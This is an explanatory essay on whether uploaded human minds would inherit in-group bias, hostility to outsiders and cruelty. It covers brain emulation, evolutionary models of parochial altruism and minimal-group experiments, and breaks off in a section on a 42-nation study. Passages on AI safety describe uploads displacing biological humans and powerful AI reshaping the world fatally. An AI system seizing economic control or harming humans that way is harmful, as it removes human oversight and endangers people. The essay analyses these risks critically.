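# In-group bias, hostility to outsiders and cruelty in uploaded human minds

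## What is an uploaded human mind, and why would anyone entrust the future to one?

A brain emulation, or upload, is a computer program that reproduces how a particular person's brain works closely enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has made one yet, of a human or any other animal. Neuroscientists want emulations as research tools. Some people who worry about advanced AI want them because, if machines will one day outthink humanity and shape the long-term future, they would prefer machines that started out as people. The alternative is designed AI, an artificial mind whose dispositions come from engineering and training rather than from a copied brain. An upload would begin with human values, but also with everything else in a human brain, including favouritism towards one's own kind, hostility to outsiders, a readiness to see victims as less than human and, in some people,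 a taste for cruelty.

### How one would copy a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the standard description of how a human mind could be uploaded. Builders would have to scan a brain, turn the scan into a model, and run the model on a computer.

Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. The finest branches of a neuron are about 50 nanometres across, so after death technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image every section under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. A synapse is a junction where one cell signals to the next.

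A model of a brain needs more than a connectome, which leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of the cells on either side (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). So the second step is to work out how each kind of neuron turns input into output, and how synapses strengthen or weaken with use, which is a large part of how a brain learns. Researchers study this by recording from living brains, and by switching single cells on or off to see which others respond.

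To run the model, the computer then stores the state of every neuron and synapse, applies the rules to calculate their state a moment later, and repeats. The program also needs a body, at least a simulated one, and surroundings to perceive and act in.

Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that a complete database of the brain's low-level parts, plus the local rules that update them, would be enough to emulate a mind, even if the builders never learned how those parts produce intelligence or consciousness. This makes uploading look more feasible, but it also means that builders could copy a generous or a spiteful person without knowing what in the brain makes them so, or what to leave out.

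The word "emulation" has a stricter sense than "simulation", and the difference matters for questions of character. Write a brain's state at time $t$ as $x(t)$, its input as $I$ and its output as $O(t)$. Then

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)),$$

where $f$ carries the brain from one state to the next and $g$ turns states into behaviour. A second system simulates the first if, from the same starting state and the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its own step-to-step rule is also $f$, give or take a one-to-one relabelling of states. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate this with a language model that has learned to write like the author of a diary. Ask it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions and it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation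 would either find the memory or report that it had none. The same goes for temperament. A program that imitates a kind person's letters can be kind merely because the letters are, while an emulation inherits whatever produced the letters, along with whatever the writer kept out of them.

No copy would behave exactly like its original for long. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. A copy that meets this standard does things the original might well have done.

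### The ladder of success

Success comes in degrees, and Sandberg and Bostrom rank them:

| Level | Name | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all the objects at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A database that joins scan and parts list, with an entry for each low-level part |
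| 3 | Functional brain emulation | The model shows basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The model shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | The model's activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other, and most of that brain's memories and skills survive |
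| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The emulation can fill a human role, such as a job; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell it from the original |
| 6b | Mind emulation | The emulation has conscious experience of the same kind as the original |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The emulation really is a continuation of the original person |

The difference between levels 4 and 5 matters most here. A level 4 emulation would behave and learn as humans do without being any particular person, while a level 5 emulation would be a specific individual. For an animal, Sandberg and Bostrom propose that someone who knew it should be able to recognise its level 5 emulation. A level 4 emulation would already have any trait that nearly all humans share. If a trait varies from person to person, how it appears in a level 5 emulation would depend on whose brain was scanned.

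A faithful emulation keeps the original person's dispositions, memories and ways of learning, with nothing deliberately changed. This corresponds to about level 5. Levels 6b and 6c depend on unsettled philosophical questions, and Sandberg and Bostrom set them aside. Those levels are mostly unnecessary for studying inherited character too, since a program with no inner experience could still act on a grudge.

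Everything above level 2 rests on an assumption called scale separation, which holds that somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which finer details stop affecting the large-scale behaviour. Computers have this property, since one can reproduce what a chip does from its logic operations without tracking the currents inside it, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains turn out to resemble turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants placed the necessary level of detail somewhere between networks of individually firing neurons and the chemistry inside each cell, while a few chose a coarser or finer level.

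### How far the work has come

Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation, including a complete and accurate connectome, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting systems of chemical signals. No existing model of any animal meets them all.

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986. Yet the best recordings still capture only about half of those neurons at once. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, covers 136 of the neurons and reproduces little beyond the worm's zigzag crawl.

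Work on flies has gone further. In 2024 a Berkeley group built a model from the connectome of a fruit fly's roughly 140,000 neurons. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and scaled every connection by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they fed artificial sugar signals into its taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, though Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that they had silenced most of the virtual brain to get this result. Eon Systems has since attached the model to a simulated body. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a fly that walks towards food, stops to groom off imaginary dust, and eats. A handful of neurons control the fly's steering and speed, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one moves the body. Learning and hormones are largely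 missing.

*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest brain map so far in September 2026. It covers the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Within two weeks, many "fly brains" playing video games had appeared online. Mineault examined the demos whose code he could get and found that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one admitted that the demo had overlearned a single track of its game and barely used its visual input. Mineault concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly.

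The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre. It contains some 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120 of natural speed. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head, which was far too coarse to show single cells, so by the definitions above their model is a loose simulation.

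In the newest large project, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a Stanford team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The model might predict brain activity well, but it could not copy anyone's brain, because this kind of imaging does not pick out individual neurons. Schons thinks it plausible that people alive today will see a human emulation, within decades rather than years. Januszewski and Jain say only that modelling the whole human brain "remains out of reach".

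### The case for uploads

People were arguing about what uploads would be good for well before any of these models existed. In 2011 Anna Salamon gave a talk on the subject at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The talk was joint work with Carl Shulman. Both worked at the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and released the transcript (MIRI, 2014).

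Salamon and Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* argues that the smarter an agent is, the more deeply it can rearrange the world to suit its goals, and that most rearrangements on that scale would kill everyone. Values differ starkly even between animal species, and the range of possible values looks much larger than that, so a powerful AI would have to be designed very precisely to want to keep human arrangements around. Copying a person seems to avoid this problem because the copy already cares about the sort of thing people care about. Salamon told the audience that uploads "have our values" and would care about "your arrangement of atoms, maybe."

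In the next sentence, the speaker concedes that this "has its downsides as well" and then moves on. The transcriber notes that the accompanying slide showed soldiers marching.

A second argument is that humans are "a relatively known quantity". People have long experience with one another, but none with a designed superintelligence. In her conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon therefore suggests that existing psychological knowledge could help people choose whom to upload and design institutions that give uploads good incentives, all before the technology arrives. She also reports that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would make for a safer entry into AGI, though this shows little more than what a self-selected audience believed.

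Speed is another reason to use uploads. If one side in an AI race achieves emulation four years before its rival, and can run its uploads a thousand times faster than biological people think, its uploaded researchers would have four thousand years of working time to get the safety measures right.

Salamon and Shulman wanted uploads as an intermediate stage. They called emulation an unstable state, since simulated researchers could go on to design AI themselves, only faster, and Salamon judged it "probably better" to pass through that state than to skip it. The economist Robin Hanson describes a more permanent arrangement in his book *The Age of Em*, in which uploads dominate the economy while the remaining biological humans live at the margins on their investments. According to Scientific American's review, *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Hanson regards uploads as smarter,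 more rational and generally more successful than biological humans, and so as worthy replacements. The reviewer thinks the part about investments is too optimistic, because uploads that clever ought to find a way to take the income for themselves. Biological people would then die out unless the uploads chose to support them.

Shulman did not assume that uploads would have good character. A year after the talk, in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012), he wrote that emulations might multiply explosively and create still more capable successors, so it would be reassuring if the first ones were mentally stable, loyal, and "humane in their moral sentiments". Researchers in the field still hold the broader hope, though less confidently. Zanichelli and colleagues list, among the motives for brain emulation, AI that is easier to align with human values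 because its architecture mirrors the brain's. Schons took up the subject mainly for that reason, but says he is now less certain of it, given how fast AI is moving.

### What else the copy would bring

The case for uploads depends heavily on the claim that they would have "our values". But a scan does not separate the values we would want to guide the future from those we would not. A copy accurate enough to preserve a woman's love for her children would also preserve her contempt for the people across the border. Some human motives are also worse than indifference. A designed AI with strange goals might kill people because they were in the way, but someone who enjoys making others suffer has a reason to keep victims alive so that they continue to suffer.

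This objection is mostly about four traits. In-group bias means treating members of one's own group (the in-group) better than outsiders (the out-group), with or without wishing the outsiders harm. Out-group hostility is a willingness to harm members of another group, or pleasure when they are harmed. Dehumanization means seeing or describing people as less than fully human, for example as animals or as lacking human feelings. Everyday sadism is a tendency to enjoy other beings' suffering, which ordinary people have to varying degrees.

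A person can have one of these traits without the others. A manager who keeps promoting people from her home town shows in-group bias but may wish nobody ill, and a boy who torments his little brother for fun shows sadism toward a member of his own group.

Each of the traits is also a disposition, a readiness to act in some way that can go unused for years until a particular circumstance triggers it. A man with a short temper can be a pleasant driver on an empty road, and a passenger might ride with him for a month without suspecting anything. Then someone cuts in front of him, and he leans on the horn and shouts. He had the temper all month, so an upload made from a scan of his brain on one of the quiet days would have it too, and whether anyone saw it would depend on whether something provoked the upload.

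## How could kindness to insiders and hostility to outsiders have evolved together?

Charles Darwin suspected that war had helped make people kind, because a tribe whose members made sacrifices for one another should beat a tribe of shirkers. If he was right, devotion to one's own side and hostility to the other side have a common history, and the two might be linked in an upload. Whether they are linked depends partly on how they evolved, and researchers disagree about that.

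Kindness to insiders and hostility to outsiders both look like losing strategies. Someone who shares food with unrelated neighbours has less left for their own children. Someone who attacks the people in the next valley may die, and even if they survive, they lose trading partners and help in a bad year. Within a group, the members who leave the most children should be those who eat the shared food without contributing, stay at home when the fighting starts and get on well with the next valley. Over enough generations, natural selection should therefore eliminate both generosity and belligerence.

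The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed the best-known answer in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). They argued that neither kindness to insiders nor hostility to outsiders could have lasted alone, but that the two could have spread together. In their account, hostile people start wars, groups in which many members will risk death for the rest have an advantage in war, and the winners' children take over the losers' land. Choi and Bowles called the combination parochial altruism, which means making a personal sacrifice to help one's own group by acting against another. They tested the idea on a simulated population of foragers.

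### Four types of people in twenty groups

Each simulated person carries two genes. One makes its carrier either an altruist, who helps the group even when it leaves them worse off, or a non-altruist. The other makes its carrier either parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight. Parochial non-altruists are just as hostile to outsiders but won't risk death for anyone else's benefit.

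The population has 20 groups, each with 26 members of the same generation. Counting children and old people, a group would have about 78 members, roughly the size of three allied foraging bands.

Inside the group, altruists contribute to a public good, such as shared information or insurance against a failed hunt. Each contributor pays a cost $c$ and produces a benefit $b$, which all $n$ members share equally. Choi and Bowles chose values that satisfy

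$$b > c > b/n.$$

Every contribution makes the group as a whole better off, because $b$ is larger than $c$, but it makes the contributor worse off, because $c$ is larger than $b/n$. With the standard values, $b = 0.02$, $c = 0.01$ and $n = 26$, an altruist gives up 0.01 and gets back about 0.0008.

Tolerance pays when two groups meet peacefully. Each tolerant person then gains $g = 0.001$ from every tolerant person on the other side, while parochial people gain nothing. If $f_A$ is the share of altruists in a person's own group and $f_T'$ is the share of tolerant people in the other group, the payoffs after a peaceful meeting are:

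| | Parochial | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | $bf_A - c$ | $bf_A - c + gnf_T'$ |
| Non-altruist | $bf_A$ | $bf_A + gnf_T'$ |

Tolerant non-altruists (bottom right) do best whatever everyone else does, and they would take over if there were no wars. The simulation begins with only this type, so the other three have to arise by mutation.

### One meeting, worked through

Every generation, each group meets one other group. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* describes what can happen, and *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), also by Choi and Bowles, lists the program's steps in order. The meeting between groups $i$ and $j$ turns hostile with probability

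$$h = 1 - f_T(i)\,f_T(j),$$

where $f_T$ is the share of tolerant people in each group. Put another way, pick one person at random from each side, and the meeting stays peaceful only if both turn out to be tolerant.

Suppose that 40% of a hill group and 70% of a river group are tolerant. The chance that they meet peacefully is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the chance of a hostile meeting is 0.72, even though most of the river group would have been happy to trade.

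A hostile meeting does not always lead to war. Choi and Bowles assume, as biologists have observed in other primates, that evenly matched groups avoid fighting. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. War breaks out in a fraction $|\Delta|$ of hostile meetings. If half of the hill group and a fifth of the river group are parochial altruists, then $|\Delta| = 0.3$, and the chance that this meeting ends in war is 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.216. About half of the time, the two groups will neither trade nor fight.

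If war comes, the stronger side wins with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|\Delta|,$$

which is 0.65 here. The other 35% of wars are draws, and the weaker side never wins.

Each fighter on either side dies with probability 0.14, whether the war ends in victory or a draw. The hill group has 13 fighters and loses about two of them on average. If it wins, the program then kills each surviving member of the river group, fighter or not, with probability $2.5 \times |\Delta|$, or 0.75. About 20 of the river group's 26 members die, and children of hill couples replace them.

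After the meetings, the members of each group play the public-goods game and then reproduce. People who earned a larger share of their group's payoffs are more likely to become parents, and each child inherits each gene from one of its two parents at random. The parents then die, and a quarter of every group moves to another group chosen at random. Choi and Bowles repeated this cycle for 50,000 generations.

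### Two lasting states

The simulated population spends most of its time in either a tolerant state or a warlike one. In the tolerant state, roughly 15% of people carry the altruist gene, roughly 15% carry the parochial gene, and 4% are parochial altruists. About 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% of people carry each gene, two-thirds are parochial altruists, and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. War in this state kills 3.6% of the population in each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate for real foragers that is more than three times as high, so their model doesn't depend on an implausibly high rate of war deaths.

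Chance events in mating, migration or battle sometimes shift the population from one state to the other. The change can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, which is quick by evolutionary standards.

The warlike state lasts even though a parochial altruist would, on average, leave more children as one of the other types. Each fighter improves the group's chance of winning, and survivors share in the gains, but the risk of dying far outweighs this benefit. Groups of similar strength avoid war, so parochial altruists who fight and win have usually faced a group with fewer of their kind. Children from the winning group, which is rich in parochial altruists, then settle the losers' land. In this process, which biologists call group selection, the type becomes less common within each group, but this loss is offset as groups with many such members replace groups with few.

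The result depends on the settings. Larger groups or more migration make groups more alike, which makes both war deaths and parochial altruists rarer. When victors kill more of the losers, both become more common. Exactly how much altruism harms the altruist and helps others makes little difference.

### Separate genes

Love of one's own group and hatred of others are separate traits in the model, each with its own gene. The program shuffles the two genes in every generation, so a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist have children of all four types in equal proportions. Choi and Bowles did this deliberately, to avoid building in the link they wanted to explain. Even in the warlike state, the genes remain close to independent. If 85% of people carry each gene, about 72% would carry both by chance, and about two-thirds do in the simulation. Knowing that someone in the model is generous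 therefore tells you almost nothing about whether they are also hostile. Each trait makes the other more advantageous across the population, but a particular person, or their upload, can have one without the other.

Real people also seem to vary separately in the two traits. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) describe a person's preferences by

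$$u = x + \alpha x_i + \gamma x_o,$$

where $x$ is the person's own payoff, $x_i$ the payoff of someone in their group and $x_o$ the payoff of an outsider. A generous person has a high $\alpha$, and someone who favours insiders has a $\gamma$ lower than their $\alpha$. Earlier researchers had inferred parochialism by comparing how much people gave to insiders and to outsiders. That method breaks down for selfish people, who give nothing to anybody and so look perfectly impartial. Böhm and colleagues instead asked participants to divide money between themselves and an insider, and then, with nothing at stake for themselves, between an insider and an outsider.

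In their German and American samples, more generous people were less parochial, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62. Among the Nyangatom, a small society in Ethiopia that often has deadly fights with its neighbours, the correlation was zero. Across all five studies, the most common combination was generosity with impartiality between groups, at 43% of measurements. This combination roughly matches the tolerant altruist, which stays rare in both of the model's lasting states.

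That mismatch is limited evidence, because dividing small sums of money is very different from deciding whether to join a raid. The choice of out-group also matters a great deal. When Böhm and colleagues asked 111 Nyangatom about a hostile neighbouring people, 100 of them favoured their own side.

### How much the model assumes

Choi and Bowles wrote that they had shown only how a genetic predisposition to war might have evolved, if one exists. They did not claim to have found such genes. They also noted that teaching and other kinds of socialisation can redirect or even override human parochialism.

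Hannes Rusch reviewed this family of models in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans* (2014) and warned of two ways to misread them. Fighters may profit from war themselves, in which case what looks like sacrifice is partly self-interest. A model's rules for conflict can also turn group members into close relatives without the modellers noticing. This could happen when the children of one group resettle a whole conquered site. Choi and Bowles had anticipated both points. They calculated that fighting is a net loss to the fighter, and they argued that large groups, random mating and heavy migration rule out favouritism towards close kin. But these replies depend on the settings they chose, and Rusch's concern about kinship would apply more strongly to a model with smaller groups or less migration.

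Later theorists have explained war in other ways. In *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* (2017), each person joins in only when it serves their own reproductive interests, with no sacrifice for the group, and the model fits the broad patterns of ethnography and archaeology. In *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism*, Micheletti, Ruxton and Gardner (2020) rely on kin selection, in which a gene spreads because its carriers help relatives who carry it too. They describe the evidence that altruism and hostility occur together in real societies as mixed. So war may well have shaped human psychology in a different way from the one Choi and Bowles describe.

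Choi and Bowles's model depends on assumptions about how often early people fought and how many they killed. In an editorial called *Parochial Altruism* (2016), Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann accepted that the model is consistent if these assumptions hold, but found the evidence for them mixed. At the standard settings, if one side's share of fighters exceeds the other's by 40 percentage points and it wins, it kills everyone in the losing group. But two groups meet only once in a generation, so each war represents some 25 years of raids.

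In 2025, Böhm and colleagues reported that most scholars consider the genetic version of the model implausible. One of those colleagues, the anthropologist Luke Glowacki, thinks war is very old, so the verdict doesn't come only from people who believe in a peaceful past. The group finds a cultural version more promising, in which people's preferences shift within a lifetime or over a few generations. If this version is right, conflict should make people both more generous to insiders and more parochial.

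Their evidence only partly fits this. Among the Nyangatom, 54% of those living near the border reported involvement in violent conflict in the previous six months, compared with 16% of those in the interior. The border people were more generous to fellow Nyangatom but no more parochial. Böhm and colleagues also compared each American participant's attitudes across two pairs of groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters. Participants were slightly more parochial, but no more generous, in the pairing where they saw more conflict. The original model can't explain why parochialism would vary between out-groups, since its parochial gene makes people equally hostile to all of them.

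Whether hostility to outsiders comes from genes or culture matters less for uploads than for evolutionary theory, because a brain scan would capture it either way.

### The disputed record of early war

In *The controversial origins of war and peace*, Glowacki (2024) sorts researchers into two camps. Some think war is older than farming and possibly older than the human species. Others think it arose only when people settled down, stored food and formed hierarchies. Glowacki defines war as members of one group banding together to kill members of another. This definition doesn't require armies or fortresses, and it covers wolves and some ants as well as people.

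Supporters of the view that war has shallow evolutionary roots point out that archaeologists have found no unambiguous evidence of war from before roughly 10,000 to 14,000 years ago. Glowacki replies that very few earlier skeletons are available to examine. Only about a dozen sites have yielded particularly informative human remains from almost 200,000 years of African prehistory, and most of the finds are teeth and isolated bone fragments. These remains also provide no proof that anyone died in childbirth or was killed by an elephant, but nobody concludes from this that such deaths never happened.

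Where enough skeletons survive, they don't always support the idea that crowding led to war. Researchers who examined 382 skeletons from the Nile Valley found more injuries from violence in the earlier, sparser populations than in the later, denser ones.

Because old bones are scarce, both camps rely on anthropologists' accounts of hunter-gatherers from recent centuries. The best-known case for shallow roots is a 2013 study by Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg, who counted 148 killings in accounts of 21 mobile foraging societies. They classed only 34% as killings between groups and concluded that such foragers are not especially warlike. A later reanalysis that dropped the unclear cases put the figure at 50.8%.

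Glowacki's more serious complaint is that Fry and Söderberg gave a society a zero if an account described war but gave no specific deaths. The Yukaghir of Siberia therefore appear in the study as a people without war. Yet the ethnography it used describes them as always on the lookout for two neighbouring peoples "in order to kill them", and reports that they posted watchmen against raids. Glowacki finds much the same problem with the Andaman Islanders, the Kaska and the Micmac.

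His criticism of the coding seems right, and broader surveys support him. One found that 90% of foraging societies had war more often than "rarely or never". But the model depends on a death rate, which a survey of how often people went to war doesn't provide. Because so few older skeletons exist, estimates of that rate have to rely heavily on recent foragers, many of whom had lost their best land to farmers or lived under the control of a state. Glowacki makes this objection to treating the peaceful Semai or Mbuti as typical of early humans, but it also makes warlike recent foragers an uncertain guide.

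Glowacki thinks that even occasional killing between groups could have shaped human evolution, as rare attacks by predators can shape a species. This is a good argument that war had some effect, but it doesn't show that the effect was strong enough for natural selection to preserve a willingness to sacrifice one's own interests for the group.

### Trade, marriage and weeping with the enemy

Early humans also dealt peacefully with other groups, and the physical traces of this go back further than those of war. According to Glowacki, people were trading toolmaking stone at least 300,000 years ago. Ostrich eggshell beads passed between groups across more than 3,000 kilometres of Africa, starting about 50,000 years ago. Marriage probably moved people between groups too. Such contact matters for the model because heavy migration makes groups more alike and weakens selection through war.

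Recent foragers could turn from war to peace within a few years. Andaman raiders rushed a sleeping camp at dawn and shot as many men as they could, but after one or two such fights the two sides usually made peace. At the peace ceremony the visitors acted out their anger, and then everyone sat down and wept together. The two sides exchanged weapons and gifts and camped in the same place for several days. The Ona of Tierra del Fuego ended blood feuds by letting each side shoot blunted arrows at the other. The Walbiri of western Australia traded with their enemies between raids.

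Each of Choi and Bowles's simulated people is born hostile or tolerant and stays that way, and the population takes thousands of years to move from war to peace. The Andaman Islanders, by contrast, seem to have had a disposition to fight that particular circumstances could trigger and a ceremony could switch off. In *The evolution of war*, Lopez (2015) argues that critics often misunderstand peaceful societies when they take them as proof that people have no evolved adaptations for fighting, since a society may have been peaceful only because nothing triggered the disposition.

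### Killing among chimpanzees

Researchers can count births after chimpanzees fight a war, which they cannot do from the archaeological record. They have followed the Ngogo community in Uganda's Kibale National Park since 1995. Between 1998 and 2008 its members killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups, 13 of whom lived to the northeast. In 2009 the Ngogo chimpanzees moved into the northeastern victims' land, which enlarged their territory by 22%.

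In *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) compare the three years before the expansion with the three years after it. Births rose from 15 to 37, and the chance of an infant dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. Wood and colleagues checked whether more fruit could explain the change, but the proportion of trees in fruit had not increased. They estimate that a female who lived to 50 would raise 7.4 young to age three under the new conditions, compared with 2.2 under the old ones. Males did nearly all the killing, and they shared in the benefit because males of the community fathered all of its infants.

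This is direct evidence that killing outsiders can be beneficial, though it comes from one community and one expansion. It doesn't show that the killers were altruists, since males who fought may well have benefited overall. But a male who let the others fight would also have gained from the new land, so we still need to explain why any one of them took the risk.

The Ngogo community has since split into two groups, one of which attacked the other. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) describes how two clusters, the Western and the Central, began to avoid each other in 2015. The ranking of the males had just changed, and several adult males who may have linked the clusters had died the year before. By 2018 the clusters had become separate groups with their own territories. Over the next six years the Western group, which had 83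 members, repeatedly attacked the Central group, which had 107. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Western group killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants.

The victims had once been the attackers' companions. Researchers had reported only one such split before, at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s. Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* (2026) reports that males of one Gombe faction killed an adult female and all six males of the other. Researchers had been feeding the Gombe chimpanzees, and some critics blamed the violence on that, but nobody fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo.

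Aaron Sandel, who led the study, argues that if animals without language, ethnicity or ideology can fall into lethal conflict when their relationships break down, then such markers may be secondary in human conflicts. He also cautions against calling the animals' conflict a civil war.

Chimpanzees are an unreliable guide to early humans, however. The last common ancestor of the two species lived six to nine million years ago, and bonobos are just as closely related to people as chimpanzees are. Bonobo groups sometimes groom one another and share food, and Glowacki knew of no killings between them when he wrote his review. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (2026) has since reported a death. Bonobos are not especially gentle in general either, according to *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (2026). Chimpanzees also vary,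 and those in eastern Africa, where Ngogo lies, typically kill outsiders more often than those at the Taï site in the west. Wood and colleagues leave open whether anything like the Ngogo expansion played a part in human evolution.

### Reputation instead of war

Kindness to insiders may have evolved without war. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (2022) mentions two alternatives to war as an explanation for human cooperation. People may have come to depend on one another to raise children, or to find food.

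In 2016, the social psychologists Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune proposed that people favour insiders because of reciprocity and reputation. People often help group members who will never repay them, because they expect help from some other member later. Anyone known for taking and never giving risks being left out. On this view, favouring insiders serves a person's own interests even when there is no enemy, and it doesn't imply a wish to see outsiders suffer. This largely removes the puzzle that Choi and Bowles set out to solve, because kindness that benefits the helper can evolve without war.

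To explain hostility, Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023) propose in *Parochial reciprocity* that people harm outsiders mainly to retaliate for an attack on their group or to prevent one they expect. Fighting back may give the group a reputation for toughness that deters later attacks. Those who fight may also benefit personally, by belonging to a larger or richer group or by winning its members' respect.

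Unprovoked attacks invite revenge on the attackers' own group. Columbus and colleagues cite the Waorani of Ecuador, whose fiercest raiders had trouble getting others to live with them because people feared revenge. In laboratory games, too, most people help their own group but choose not to hurt the other group unless it poses a threat.

People's behaviour today cannot settle what happened in the Pleistocene, and a readiness to strike back at dangerous neighbours might itself have spread through war. But the Andaman peacemakers and the generous people who turn out to be impartial fit reciprocity better than they fit a fixed hostility to all outsiders. A copy of someone with this reciprocal psychology would probably leave harmless strangers alone, but it might attack first if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that they were about to attack.

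## How strong is in-group bias, and is it found everywhere?

People favour their own group even when it was formed minutes earlier and means nothing. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) showed this in experiments with schoolboys in Bristol, led by the social psychologist Henri Tajfel. The experiments removed the usual explanations for conflict between groups. The boys' groups had no shared past and no conflicting interests, and the members never met as a group.

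The boys were 14 and 15 years old. Some guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen, and others chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he was in, such as the overestimators or the Klee group. They said they had grouped the boys by their answers, but they had assigned them at random, as Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect*. No boy knew who else was in his group.

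Each boy then divided money between other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group. He never paid himself. The experimenters gave him tables of paired payments, and he had to pick one column from each. One of the best-known tables looks like this when the top row goes to a member of his own group:

| | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
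| Insider gets | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Outsider gets | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |

The column on the far right gives the insider the most money and has the largest total, 44 points. The middle column is fair. In the far-left column the two boys get only 8 points between them, but the insider gets 6 more than the outsider. So a boy who picks 12 and 11 over 19 and 25 gives a member of his own group 7 fewer points to stop an outsider from getting more than him.

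Many boys made choices of this kind. The size of the total had no significant effect on how they divided the money. The wish to put their own group as far ahead as possible had the clearest effect. Wanting your group to do well is different from wanting it to do better than another group. The second wish can leave everybody poorer, so it would be a bad motive in a powerful upload.

But the tables may exaggerate the bias. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists portray human nature, points out that the boys could not use ordinary reasons for giving someone money, such as need or merit. The group labels were almost all they had to go on, and they may have guessed that the experimenters expected them to use the labels.

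### How large the bias is

Researchers have since run hundreds of experiments in which people can help an insider or an outsider at some cost to themselves. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, combined the results and found an average effect of $d = 0.32$. Here

$$d = \frac{\text{average help to insiders} - \text{average help to outsiders}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

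and the standard deviation measures how much people's decisions vary anyway.

If people had no bias, a randomly chosen decision about an insider would be more favorable than a randomly chosen decision about an outsider half of the time. With $d = 0.32$, it is more favorable about 59% of the time, assuming that decisions follow a bell curve. People do favor insiders, but most of the variation in how they treat one another comes from things other than group membership.

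The bias also depends on the situation. In games where one player hands out money and the other has no say, $d$ was 0.19, or about 55% on the same measure. In games where each player's earnings depend on what the other does, it was 0.42, or about 62%. Balliet and colleagues also found that the gap came from extra kindness to insiders, with no sign that people treated outsiders worse than they would treat anyone else. Testing whether people will actively harm outsiders requires different experiments.

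Nobody would notice a bias this small in a single decision, but an official who allocated housing for a whole city would apply it thousands of times.

### Forty-two nations

Most of those experiments used students in rich countries. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) covered 18,411 people recruited online, in samples chosen to match each nation's mix of ages, genders and incomes.

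Every participant played a prisoner's dilemma 12 times, with a new partner each time. Each player had 10 units of money and chose how many to give to the other, who received double that amount. The pair earned the most in total if both gave everything, but each player earned more by keeping everything. Some partners came from the participant's own nation, some came from another nation, and for the rest the participant wasn't told the nationality. To make the stakes comparable across nations, the researchers set each unit equal to two and a half minutes of the average wage in the participant's nation.

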